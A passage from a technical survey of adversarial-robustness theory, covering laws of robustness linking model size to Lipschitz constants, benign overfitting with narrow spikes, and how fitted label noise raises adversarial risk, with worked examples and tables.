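The adversarial perturbation depends only on the distribution of the data, so it transfers between networks trained on separate samples. This may also explain the transfer Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on different halves of MNIST. The result is also compatible with the fragile-features account. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's gives a pattern that predicts the class of new inputs, but the pattern is weak compared with the distance between clusters. A network could recognise each cluster separately, but gradient training leads it to rely on the weaker shared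 pattern.

The conditions are demanding for inputs the size of photographs. The theorem requires

k · (c + 4σ√d · ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d · ln d + 1)/10

where c is the largest inner product between two centres, in absolute value, and σ is the spread of a cluster in each direction. With d = 3,072, perpendicular centres and very tight clusters (σ = 1/√d), it allows at most nine clusters. With σ = 1, when the clusters are about as wide as their distance from the origin, it allows none. Frei and colleagues therefore proved that the mechanism exists, but image datasets are outside the range of their proof.

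### Which kind of smoothing would help

A score that swings between training points needs a different remedy from a boundary that is too simple. In the wave example, a penalty on slope removes the swings and leaves the true rule. In the disc example, the linear score has no swings to remove, and a method that favours straighter boundaries would keep the vulnerable line.

A classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant relative to its margin without having a straight boundary. To have an absolute value of at least 1 on every disc, a linear score needs a slope of 1/0.008, or 125, while a score based on the distance to the staircase needs a slope of only 6.5. The robust staircase rule is therefore smoother by this measure, even though its boundary has more corners.

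A penalty can easily favour the less robust of the two ReLU networks. Weight decay favours the overlapping network because its weights are smaller. If these were the only candidates, a limit on the steepest slope anywhere would also favour it, because the isolating network is steeper far from the data. Only the slope close to the training examples identifies the robust network. A limit on the overall slope could still work with a more flexible model. Examples of opposite classes are about 78 apart, so some function fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of 0.026, which guarantees the prediction at each training example up to a distance of 39. Training would have to find such a function, and favouring small weights does not by itself lead to one.

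## 2020–2026: model size and the smoothness of the fit

If two training points lie a distance r apart and have scores of +1 and −1, any function that fits both has a slope of at least 2/r somewhere between them. This is why the closely spaced points in the earlier unit square example forced the score to be so steep. Random points in many dimensions are much farther apart. Among 60,000 random points on a unit sphere in 784 dimensions (the numbers of training images and pixels per image in MNIST), even the closest two are about 1.25 apart, so whatever their labels, some function fits them all with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.6.

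Since 2020, several groups have proved that small models cannot fit noisy labels smoothly, even when a smooth function that fits them exists. If these theorems apply to real networks, part of the damage from fitting noise comes from the network being too small, and a larger network could fit the same wrong labels more smoothly.

### One neuron for each training example

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered networks with a single hidden layer of k neurons. Their inputs are random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and each label is +1 or −1 by coin toss. They conjectured that every such network that fits n examples has a Lipschitz constant of at least

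c · √(n/k)

where c is a fixed number. Each neuron has d weights, so about n/d neurons are enough to memorise the labels. At that size the conjectured Lipschitz constant is about √d, or 28 for 784 inputs. To bring it down to a value that does not grow with d, the network needs about n neurons, one for each example.

With that many neurons, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

s(x) = Σᵢ 10yᵢ · max(0, xᵢ · x − 0.9)

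Each neuron responds only to inputs close to its own training example, and no input activates two neurons, so the slope on the sphere never exceeds 10. The isolating network described earlier works the same way. If the conjecture is right, no network with far fewer neurons can fit the labels this smoothly.

Small networks have steep scores because they bring distant points close together. A network with k neurons responds to an input only through k directions. Suppose a network with 784 inputs and 10 neurons fits 2,000 random labels. Two random training points are about 1.41 apart, but they differ by only about 0.16 along 10 typical directions. An attacker who moves one point by 0.16 in those directions gives it the same score as the other, although the two are still far apart in the remaining directions. If their labels are +1 and −1, the score changes by 2 over a distance of 0.16, a slope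 of about 12.5.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that choosing directions that separate the two classes better helps by at most a constant factor when there are at least as many examples as dimensions. The resulting bound is of order √(d/k), which agrees with the conjecture when n is close to d but is too weak when n is much larger. They also proved matching bounds for some networks whose neurons compute polynomials. For general networks without bias terms, they proved the √(n/k) bound only for a quantity calculated from the sizes of the weights. Like the layer-by-layer bounds of 2013, this quantity can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant.

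Their experiments were consistent with the conjecture. They trained ReLU networks on random points with random labels, kept the networks that memorised the labels, and recorded the steepest slope at 1,000 new random points. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 neurons, the steepest slope stayed roughly constant as they raised the dimension from 10 to 5,000. With only 10n/d neurons, it grew roughly in proportion to √d. The networks may be steeper elsewhere, so these figures are lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

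### The theorem for general models

A year later, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar bound for almost any kind of model, including deep networks. It counts parameters instead of neurons. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions to below the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

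(ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise level, the average variance of the label given the input, and ε is how far the model's mean squared training error lies below σ². The formula omits logarithmic factors. Suppose the labels are ±1 and a random 5% of them are wrong. The noise level is then 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is the mean squared error of a model that predicts the average label at every input. A model that fits every label exactly has ε = σ² = 0.19, so the factor ε/σ is 0.44. If the labels are entirely random, the factor for such a model is 1.

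A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, so √(nd/p) equals the conjecture's √(n/k). The table gives this quantity for n = 60,000 and d = 784, with all constants set to 1.

| Parameters | Neurons, if the network has one hidden layer | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 77 | 28 |
| 1 million | 1,300 | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 13,000 | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 60,000 | 1.0 |

The classical rule is that a model needs about as many parameters as examples to fit arbitrary labels. To fit them smoothly, it needs d times as many, or about 47 million in this example.

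That is roughly the number of parameters needed to store the training set. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth fit that does this by placing a bump of height +1 or −1 at each training point, which falls to zero at a distance of 1. The fit takes n(d + 1) parameters, enough for the coordinates and label of every example. A smaller model with p parameters can use the same construction after projecting the data onto p/n dimensions. With a million parameters, it keeps about 17 of the 784 dimensions. The projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about 6.9, so the bumps have to be steeper by the same factor. The bound is therefore close to the best possible for data of this kind.

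The proof takes four steps, given here for random ±1 labels and without constants:

1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. In high dimensions its scores cluster around a single value, so they cannot often be near +1 and also often be near −1. One of the two has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n examples need the rarer score. The examples are independent, so the function fits all of them with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
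3. If there are N such functions to choose from, the probability that at least one fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²).
4. With p parameters of limited size, a model can produce about eᵖ noticeably different functions. If p is well below nd/L², probably none of them fits the data, so any model that does fit has an L of at least about √(nd/p).

The argument covers every function the model can represent, so a better training algorithm cannot avoid its conclusion. Bubeck and Sellke showed that training a large network and then distilling it into a small one improves the small network's bound by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

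### What the conditions require

The clustering in step 1 is the isoperimetry condition. It requires that, for any function f with Lipschitz constant L and any distance t,

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

for some moderate number c. With c = 1 and d = 784, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by more than 0.2 on at most about 3 inputs in 10 million. For L = 10 the right-hand side is above 1, so the formula gives no restriction. Points spread evenly over a unit sphere satisfy the condition, as do normally distributed points with a suitable scale. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, for instance one for each class.

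Images are probably less concentrated than this, since Gilmer and colleagues found that a set containing 1% of MNIST digits can lie far from most of the others, which is impossible on a high-dimensional sphere. Bubeck and Sellke say they could prove a bound of order n√d/p under a weaker concentration condition. With a million parameters, this bound is 1.7 instead of 6.9.

The theorem also needs a limit on the size of the parameters, because one number with enough digits can encode many different functions. For example, a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter can fit at least three quarters of the labels on up to 2ᵈ/100 random points. Its Lipschitz constant is only of order d¹·⁵, far below what the formula would give for p = 1. But that parameter has to range up to 2 to the power 2ᵈ, far beyond the weights of any real network. Because of the size limit, the theorem does not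 fully settle the 2020 conjecture, which allows weights of any size.

The theorem also requires label noise. Without it, the true rule might be smooth and have few parameters, and a small model could fit the data by learning that rule. For example, a linear rule in 784 dimensions has only 784 weights, however many training examples there are. The theorem therefore applies only to models that fit noise, which makes it a result about overfitting in a strict sense. Bubeck and Sellke noted that a small model can avoid the bound if training stops before it fits the noise, and they cited experiments from 2020 in which stopping adversarial training early had helped.

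With its stated constants, the formal version also requires at least 1.4 million examples for an exact fit to data with 5% wrong labels and a 5% risk that the guarantee fails. This holds even when the data come from a single isoperimetric distribution. So the table shows only how the bound scales with model size, not a guaranteed Lipschitz constant for a network trained on MNIST.

### Which dimension should count?

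The 784 pixels of a digit do not vary independently, and many of them are almost always black. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggested replacing d with an effective dimension, roughly the number of ways real images vary. They proved this is valid for data on certain curved surfaces and hoped it would hold more widely. They described the comparisons with real data that followed as highly speculative.

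For MNIST, "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" uses results that Madry and colleagues obtained with adversarially trained networks of different sizes. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The paper estimates the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit by multiplying the number of training examples by the data's effective dimension. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, while the classical rule of one parameter per example gives tens of thousands.

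The theorem comes closer than the classical rule, but its predicted range is wide, spanning a factor of ten, and the jump still happened below it. The comparison also mixes different quantities, because the theorem concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant for the ℓ2 norm, while the experiments measured accuracy on new digits under an ℓ∞ attack. Because MNIST has hardly any wrong labels, the researchers had to treat the hard-to-classify digits, a few per cent of the total, as noise.

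In "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" (2021), Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They based this on 14 million images with 200,000 values each, assuming an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to a billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist because nobody had trained a large enough one.

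That estimate depends heavily on its inputs. One of the studies they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which lowers the requirement to about 560 million parameters, within the range of the networks of the time. They warned that such estimates may not suit their theorem, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The number of images could also be about ten times smaller, since the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet has only about 1.2 million training images. Depending on these choices, the theorem could imply that the networks of 2021 were far too small or already large enough.

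### Bounds without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the concentration condition. They proved that, for noisy data anywhere within a ball of radius 1, a model with p parameters that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/p). This bound lacks the factor √d because that factor came from the clustering of scores in high dimensions.

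This bound is too weak to restrict overparameterised models. With a million parameters and 60,000 training examples, it gives a minimum slope of 0.24. Fitting a +1 and a −1 already takes a slope of at least 1, because two points in a ball of radius 1 are at most 2 apart. The bound exceeds 1 only when the model has fewer parameters than training examples, and the proven constants weaken it further.

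Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and note that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. That observation is also compatible with the stronger law if CIFAR-10 has an effective dimension of about 20. A lower bound that holds for all distributions does not settle how many parameters a particular dataset needs.

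They also present their theorem as a proof of the 2020 conjecture for networks with bounded weights. However, the conjectured bound has the number of neurons under the square root, and each neuron has about d parameters. In terms of parameters, the conjectured bound is √(nd/p), so the new bound is smaller by a factor of √d.

Their second theorem applies to any function, regardless of its number of parameters. If the function fits n noisy examples in d dimensions with error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d). When n points fill a d-dimensional ball, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, and because the labels are noisy, some neighbours have different labels, so the function must change quickly between them. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 245 in two dimensions, 3.0 in ten and 1.01 in 784.

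The proof also divides this quantity by a constant of at least 768, so in ten dimensions the theorem guarantees a slope above 1 only with more than 10²⁸ examples. Like the density theorem of Belkin and colleagues, it describes what happens as the number of examples grows indefinitely, and it has little bearing on training sets of realistic size.

Wu and colleagues call this effect a curse of big data, and suggest that practitioners with very large datasets might discard some examples or add input coordinates that spread the data out. But the theorem applies only to models that fit the noise, and with plenty of data a model can average the noise away. Wu and colleagues also proved that for some distributions, any learner restricted to smooth functions needs a number of examples exponential in d to predict well. Discarding data could therefore make a smooth fit possible but inaccurate.

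All these theorems measure the fit by squared error, but most classifiers train with other losses. Bubeck and Sellke sketched an extension to other losses. According to *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), Das, Batra and Srivastava generalised the law in 2025 to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes the common ones for classification. The need for a large model is therefore probably not an artefact of squared error.

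### Large models can still be rough

The theorems set a lower bound on the steepness of a model of a given size, and a large model may be much steeper than that. In the previous section's wave example, √(nd/p) is about 0.07, but the score falls beside each training point with an average slope of nearly 700. Similarly, Vardi and colleagues trained wide networks that were almost as vulnerable as their narrow ones.

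A classifier can also have a large Lipschitz constant L and a low adversarial error, because its score may be steep only in places that almost no input is close to. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can interpolate the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so the steepness that their theorem guarantees may be very rare. Paleka and Sanyal's classifier on the sphere, for example, fits noise with almost no adversarial error. For a fixed margin m, a large L makes the m/L guarantee too small to be useful, but the predictions may still be stable.

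A smooth interpolating function isn't necessarily a good classifier. The bump construction fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with n or d. But random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, and each bump extends only a distance of 1 from its training point, so the score is zero at almost every new input. A model needs enough parameters to fit the noise smoothly, and it also needs some way to learn the true rule.

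### Measured slopes in networks of different sizes

Nobody can calculate the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network in reasonable time, so experimenters measure slopes at sample points. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) trained convolutional networks and ResNets of up to 64 different widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels randomised and no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. For each network, they measured the steepest slope of the scores at every training image and calculated the root mean square of these slopes.

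This average slope rose with width, peaked at the smallest width at which the networks fitted all the training labels, and then fell. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the peak was at width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets. Test error peaked at the same widths, a pattern known as double descent. The same pattern appeared in vision transformers and in slopes measured at test images and at images of random noise.

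The curve has the shape one would expect from the theorem. Networks below the peak have not fitted the noise, so the bound doesn't apply to them and their scores can change gradually. At the peak, a network has barely enough capacity to fit the wrong labels, and beyond it the bound falls as the number of parameters rises. Gamba and colleagues also found that the slope kept increasing throughout training in networks near the peak. Much wider networks fitted the labels quickly, and their slopes then almost levelled off. Their weights also ended up closer to their initial values, relative to the size of those values. The researchers suggest that a large network can reach a perfect fit with smaller changes to its weights and so stays smoother overall.

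This supports the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem concerns the steepest slope anywhere, not an average over training images. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect vulnerability. A fall in the average slope reduces vulnerability only if the margins do not shrink as much. Gamba and colleagues did not measure adversarial error.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, also objected that an average slope is not enough to support claims about the Lipschitz constant. They tracked a lower bound on the constant, the steepest slope at any training input, and an upper bound, the product of the layers' individual Lipschitz constants. Both bounds peaked and then declined as networks grew wider, so the pattern does not depend on averaging.

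For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true value, at least near the data. They tested this on a two-dimensional problem with three overlapping classes, where a network had to fit some training points that lay in another class's region. The steepest slope at a training point was 136, the steepest at a million points spread over the whole input square was 144, and the upper bound was 389. The slope was steepest along the decision boundary, which passed close to training points.

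They could not search ImageNet's input space this way, so they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes. The slopes at the blends were less than twice as steep. This is reasonable evidence about typical points between images but weaker evidence about pockets, which random blends would probably miss.

They also compared two fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a miniature one-dimensional version of MNIST. During training, the lower bound grew 63-fold in a network with hidden layers of 256 units and 40-fold in one with 65,536 units. The upper bound grew 66-fold in the narrower network and 10-fold in the wider one. The wider network's slope therefore increased less, but still substantially, and the 256-fold difference in width had only a modest effect on the lower bound. Similar growth appeared when they trained with squared error, which does not reward ever larger scores, so the scale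 of the scores cannot fully explain the growth.

### The link to errors on new inputs

Bubeck and Sellke left open how training error, the Lipschitz constant and robustness on new inputs depend on one another. More and colleagues studied this problem in 2026 using the robust loss, which is the largest squared error an attacker can cause by moving an input a distance of at most ρ. They compared its average over the training set with its average over new inputs.

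Their starting point is a short inequality. If a function has mean squared training error R and Lipschitz constant L, its robust training loss is at most

(√R + Lρ)²

because moving an input by ρ changes the score by at most Lρ. On new inputs, the robust loss is at least the noise level σ², since no function can predict random label errors. A smooth function that has fitted the noise therefore does better on the training set than on new data. With 5% wrong labels, an exact fit, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is at most 0.04 on the training set and at least 0.19 on new inputs. With L = 5 the first figure rises to 0.25, and the inequality no longer guarantees a gap.

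The 0.19 comes from wrong labels among the new examples, and even the best possible predictor has at least that loss, so this gap does not measure vulnerability. The guaranteed gap is also widest for the smoothest functions, because their robust training loss is lowest. The result shows that a good robust score on noisy training data can be misleading, but not how often an attacker could make the model predict a class other than the true one.

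More and colleagues then asked how steep a function has to be to produce such a gap. They found the same n^(1/d) growth as Wu and colleagues over all bounded functions with a given Lipschitz constant. When they considered only functions with small robust loss, they found a bound that also depends on the attack distance ρ. With an exact fit, this bound levels off at σ/ρ (about 4.4 in the example) as the amount of data grows without limit, while n^(1/d) keeps growing.

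They interpret this as a change in how the required steepness scales when only the functions that training might reach are considered. But Wu and colleagues' theorem covers every function that fits below the noise level, including those that training might reach, so the steepness of these functions must still grow at least as fast as n^(1/d). The second bound levels off because the inequality behind it no longer guarantees a gap once Lρ reaches σ.

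The work is entirely theoretical, and neither bound contains the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that model size would appear in the bounds only with an extra assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. Their results therefore do not settle whether a model needs on the order of nd parameters to have low adversarial error on new inputs.

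## 2022–2026: fits that are accurate on average and wrong in narrow spikes

A function that fits noisy labels must be steep somewhere, but the steep parts can occupy a tiny fraction of the input space. Changing the value of an accurate smooth function at a thousand isolated points doesn't change its average error, because a random input never lands exactly on one of them. Widening each change into a narrow spike adds error only in proportion to the space the spikes occupy. A model can therefore fit every noisy label and still predict the labels of new inputs about as well as the best model that ignores the noise.

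Most of the theory on such fits concerns regression, where each label is a number equal to the true value f*(x) plus random error. Random inputs rarely land on a spike, but an attacker can move an input onto one. The resulting error depends on the spike's height and very little on its width.

### Weights that become infinite at a training point

Belkin and colleagues gave a simple recipe for such a fit in 2018. Their weighted nearest-neighbour rule predicts an average of the labels of the k nearest training points:

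s(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/‖x − xᵢ‖ᵃ

As x approaches a training point, that point's weight grows without limit and the average approaches that point's label, so the rule fits every label exactly.

Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere in three-dimensional space and a = 1. One training point has the noisy label 1, and its six nearest neighbours, each at distance 1 along an axis, have the correct label 0. At a small distance t from the noisy point, that point has weight 1/t and the six clean weights add up to almost exactly 6, so the prediction is about 1/(1 + 6t). If the clean points continue as a regular grid and the rule averages over 1,000 neighbours, the clean weights add up to about 240.

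| Distance from the noisy point | Prediction, 7 neighbours | Prediction, 1,000 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

If the labels are classes and the weighted rule predicts class 1 wherever the score exceeds one half, it is wrong within 0.17 of the noisy point with 7 neighbours and within 0.004 with 1,000. The plain nearest-neighbour rule would get the whole unit cube around the noisy point wrong, whereas the weighted rule gets about 2% of the cube wrong with 7 neighbours and about 0.00003% with 1,000. The prediction at the noisy point itself is 1 however many neighbours the rule uses, so an attacker who can reach that point can always cause the error.

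The exponent a must be less than half the number of dimensions d. Otherwise the nearest label has too much influence even at typical inputs, and averaging no longer removes the noise. When a < d/2, Belkin and colleagues proved that the noise adds at most about σ² · d/((d − 2a)k) to the mean squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. In the example this bound is 3σ²/k, compared with σ²/k for a plain average of k labels. If k grows at the right rate with the number of training examples n, the rule's error falls as fast as that of any method, interpolating or not.

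However, the largest error does not fall. Belkin and colleagues note that an interpolating fit to noisy labels generally cannot approach the true function at every input at once. They also cite an older scheme by Devroye and colleagues that uses all the training points as neighbours and sets a = d. Its average error goes to zero, but its prediction at any fixed input never settles, because a new noisy point occasionally lands close enough to disturb it.

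### Spikes in polynomial fits

The 2018 theorem gives the optimal rate only for true functions of limited smoothness. In *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022) proved that local polynomial regression can fit every training point exactly and still attain the optimal rate for any degree of smoothness. This method predicts the value at x by fitting a polynomial to the nearby training points, with more weight on closer ones. In their version, the weight becomes infinite at distance zero, so the prediction at each training point equals its label.

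The method normally requires the smoothness of the true function as an input, but a second version estimates it from the data. This version splits the training set in half, fits one half under several assumed degrees of smoothness, and keeps the fit that best predicts the other half. It then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and blends the two chosen fits so that near each training point the blend follows the fit that passes through that point.

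In simulations with 80 training points and a noise variance of 0.5, the spikes increased the average error even without an attacker. When the true function was x³ − x, the interpolating fit had a mean squared error of 0.037, against 0.013 for an ordinary local polynomial. Running a short moving median over the interpolating fit, which removes narrow spikes, reduced its error to 0.013, so the spikes caused nearly all of the extra error.

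Chhor and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal rate means little, because anyone can add tiny spikes by hand to a good estimate and get an interpolating function with a good mean squared error. Their method does this automatically. They expect interpolating deep networks to have the same drawback, hidden because researchers judge these models by average error and cannot easily plot them.

### Interpolating too smoothly

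Ordinary kernel methods and wide ReLU networks do not produce such narrow spikes when the input has few dimensions. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved that this makes them inaccurate when they fit noisy labels closely. The result applies to any function that fits the training labels noticeably more closely than the noise level but is not much rougher than the smoothest interpolating function the kernel allows. For a fixed number of input dimensions, the error of such a function exceeds the best possible by at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance, however much data there is. The result also covers models trained for a long time without reaching an exact fit, and very wide ReLU networks that behave like kernel methods.

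A smooth function that fits a wrong value at a training point is also wrong for some distance around it. If each of n noisy points causes errors in about 1/n of the space, the total error never becomes negligible, however large n is. In this setting, a function that fits noisy data exactly must therefore be steep to be accurate on average.

Haas and colleagues then designed a kernel that produces the required steepness. Kernel regression predicts s(x) = Σ cᵢk(x, xᵢ), a sum of bumps centred on the training points. They replaced the usual smooth bump with a smooth bump plus a spike of height ρ, so narrow that it has practically vanished by the next training point. If K is the matrix of smooth bump values between training points and I is the identity matrix, fitting every label requires

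(K + ρI)c = y

These are also the equations for ridge regression with the smooth bumps alone and a penalty of strength ρ. Between training points, where the spikes vanish, the model therefore makes the same predictions as ridge regression. At training point i, the spike adds ρcᵢ, the amount by which ridge regression misses that label. The model's error approaches the best possible as data accumulate.

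The spikes in the proof have to be narrower than about n^(−2/d), which is roughly the distance between the two closest points among n random ones. With 10,000 points, this is about 0.0001 in two dimensions but 0.16 in ten, so the spikes can be wider in higher dimensions.

To get the same behaviour from a neural network, Haas and colleagues added a small, fast sine wave to the ReLU activation:

max(0, x) + 0.014 · sin(100x + π/4)

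They trained a network with one hidden layer of 20,000 neurons on 15 noisy points from a circle. With the plain ReLU, the network fitted the noise and generalised poorly. With the added wave, it also fitted every point, but its test error was close to the best possible. The waves from different neurons peaked together at the training points and cancelled elsewhere, much like the aliases in the 2021 example of sine and cosine features. When they removed the waves after training but kept the learned weights, only the smooth part of the fit remained.

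The test used only fifteen points on a circle, and Haas and colleagues say it is unclear how to design such activations for larger networks and datasets. They did not attack the networks. An attacker who reached a training point would still get a prediction that includes all of that point's noise.

### What fitted noise costs under attack

Peng and Yang worked out this cost in January 2026 for every possible interpolating method at once. The inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, and each label is yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the noise ξᵢ is normally distributed with variance σ². The adversarial risk for a perturbation budget r is

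E[ max over x′ within r of x of (f̂(x′) − f*(x))² ]

where f̂ is the fitted function. They allow the fit to miss each label by up to δ, so δ = 0 means an exact fit. For the least favourable true function of smoothness β, every such fit has an adversarial risk of at least a constant times

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + average over x of E[ max over training points i within r of x of (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ]

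where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The smoothness β is 1 for a function with a bounded slope and larger if its higher derivatives are bounded too.

The term in r arises because the true function's value changes when the input moves. The risk compares the prediction at the moved input with the true value at the original one, so even a perfect model has some adversarial risk. If the slope of f* is at most 1 and r is 0.05, the term contributes at most 0.0025.

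The term n^(−2β/(2β + d)) is the ordinary error of estimating f* from n noisy examples. For β = 2 and 1,000 examples, it is 0.004 in one dimension and 0.14 in ten, ignoring constants.

The last term is the largest noise value the model has fitted within the attacker's reach. In the proof, if f* is zero everywhere, the labels are pure noise, and a fit within δ of every label must have an absolute value of at least |ξᵢ| − δ at training point i. The attacker moves the input to the training point in reach where this bound is largest. The argument doesn't depend on what the model does between training points, so making the model smoother there cannot remove this term.

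### More data, higher spikes

When the fit is exact and k noisy points are in reach, the last term is the expected maximum of k squared noise values, which grows roughly as 2σ² ln k. The table gives this term for normally distributed noise with σ = 1.

| Noisy points in reach | Exact fit | Residuals up to 1 | Residuals up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
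| 100 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

More training data puts more noisy points within an attacker's reach. In a unit square, an attacker who can move an input by up to 0.056 can reach about 10 of 1,000 training points, 100 of 10,000 and 1,000 of 100,000. A model that fits the training data exactly therefore becomes steadily more vulnerable as the dataset grows, even though its ordinary error may be falling. Peng and Yang call this a curse of sample size. Once enough points are in reach, the exact fit has a higher adversarial risk than a model that always predicts zero, because the true function is bounded and the fitted noise is not.

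Allowing a residual δ at the training points helps, but δ has to be large. Peng and Yang proved that the last term becomes negligible once δ exceeds a certain multiple of √(ln n). If δ grows more slowly than √(ln n), the adversarial risk cannot fall as fast as n⁻ᵇ for any b > 0, unless the perturbation budget is too small to reach a typical input's nearest training point. The largest of 10,000 normally distributed errors is about 4σ, so δ has to be large enough to leave almost all the error in the noisiest labels unfitted.

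Peng and Yang conclude that a network that fits its training data almost exactly cannot be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. Their formal condition for an almost exact fit is strict because it limits the sum of the squared residuals over the training set, not the average. With the constant from their proof and 50,000 examples, the mean squared training error must be below about a hundred-thousandth of the noise variance. Many networks described as having near-zero training error may not meet this condition.

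The curse also depends on whether attackers can reach training points. If 50,000 inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 8/255, an average of about 12 training points are in reach in three dimensions, 0.8 in four, and 0.00000005 in ten. Peng and Yang note that high dimension protects interpolating models in this way. For the same reason, the theorem, like the earlier ones on fitted label noise, has little bearing on photographs unless they are much more concentrated than it assumes.

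### When an interpolating fit reaches the bound

The interpolating fit described earlier, a good smooth estimate changed only at the training points, matches the lower bound up to a constant. Continuous functions can also match the bound if their spikes are narrow enough.

For β = 1 in one dimension, a spike radius of about n^(−5/3) is enough. With 1,000 training points, this is 0.00001, a hundredth of the average spacing between points. An attacker with budget r can exploit spikes of radius τ centred up to r + τ away, so narrowing the spikes cannot reduce this distance below r. This is the regression version of the earlier unit-square calculation, in which shrinking the pockets to a hundredth of their area barely changed the adversarial error.

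### Simulations and a small network

Peng and Yang compared several methods on data with inputs between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions when the true function is x³ − x and there are 80 training points.

| Method | Error, no attack | Error, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
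| The same, moved to within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with infinite weights, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| ReLU network with the smallest weights that fit exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the training points. Their errors without an attack are identical, so the differences under attack come entirely from how closely they fit the labels.

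For the function x + cos(3x) and an attack budget of 0.1, raising the number of training points from 80 to 300 reduced the ordinary local polynomial's error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121, but raised the error of the version with infinite weights from 1.233 to 2.246. On average, the attacker can reach 4 of the 80 points and 15 of the 300. The expected largest squared noise value is 1.24 among 4 points and 2.22 among 15. These values nearly match the errors of the version with infinite weights, which suggests that fitted noise accounts for most of its error. The match is this close partly by luck, since the number of points in reach varies from input to input.

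The ReLU network does not match the pattern of an accurate fit with narrow spikes. It was the least accurate method even without an attack, and its results varied widely between repetitions. Haas and colleagues would predict this for a network that interpolates too smoothly. In low dimensions, an accurate fit with narrow spikes is the best that interpolation can achieve, and ordinary training does not necessarily find one.

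Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 of the 392 cars in the Auto MPG dataset. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Over the same epochs, the error when an attacker could change each input by a tenth of its range more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Changing a car's weight by that much also changes its true fuel economy, which accounts for part of the error under attack. That part is the same at both epochs, so it cannot explain the increase. The later figure is uncertain, however, with a reported standard error of 1.2.

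The error under attack was lowest at about epoch 20, and the ordinary error at about epoch 30. When the network used all the features, both errors were lower, and the error under attack grew less as training continued. This fits the theory's prediction about dimension, but the extra features also carried more information about fuel economy.

### Diverging risk without local spikes

A fit can also hide noise in directions where the data hardly vary. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression with more features than examples, using the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. If θ̂ is the vector of fitted coefficients and α is the ℓ2 budget, they show that

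α² · E‖θ̂‖² + ordinary risk ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2(α² · E‖θ̂‖² + ordinary risk)

The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is the length of its coefficient vector, ‖θ̂‖, so the fit is vulnerable when its coefficients are large. Hao and Zhang proved that under the usual conditions for benign overfitting, and with enough noise, the ordinary risk goes to zero as the training set grows, while the adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed perturbation budget.

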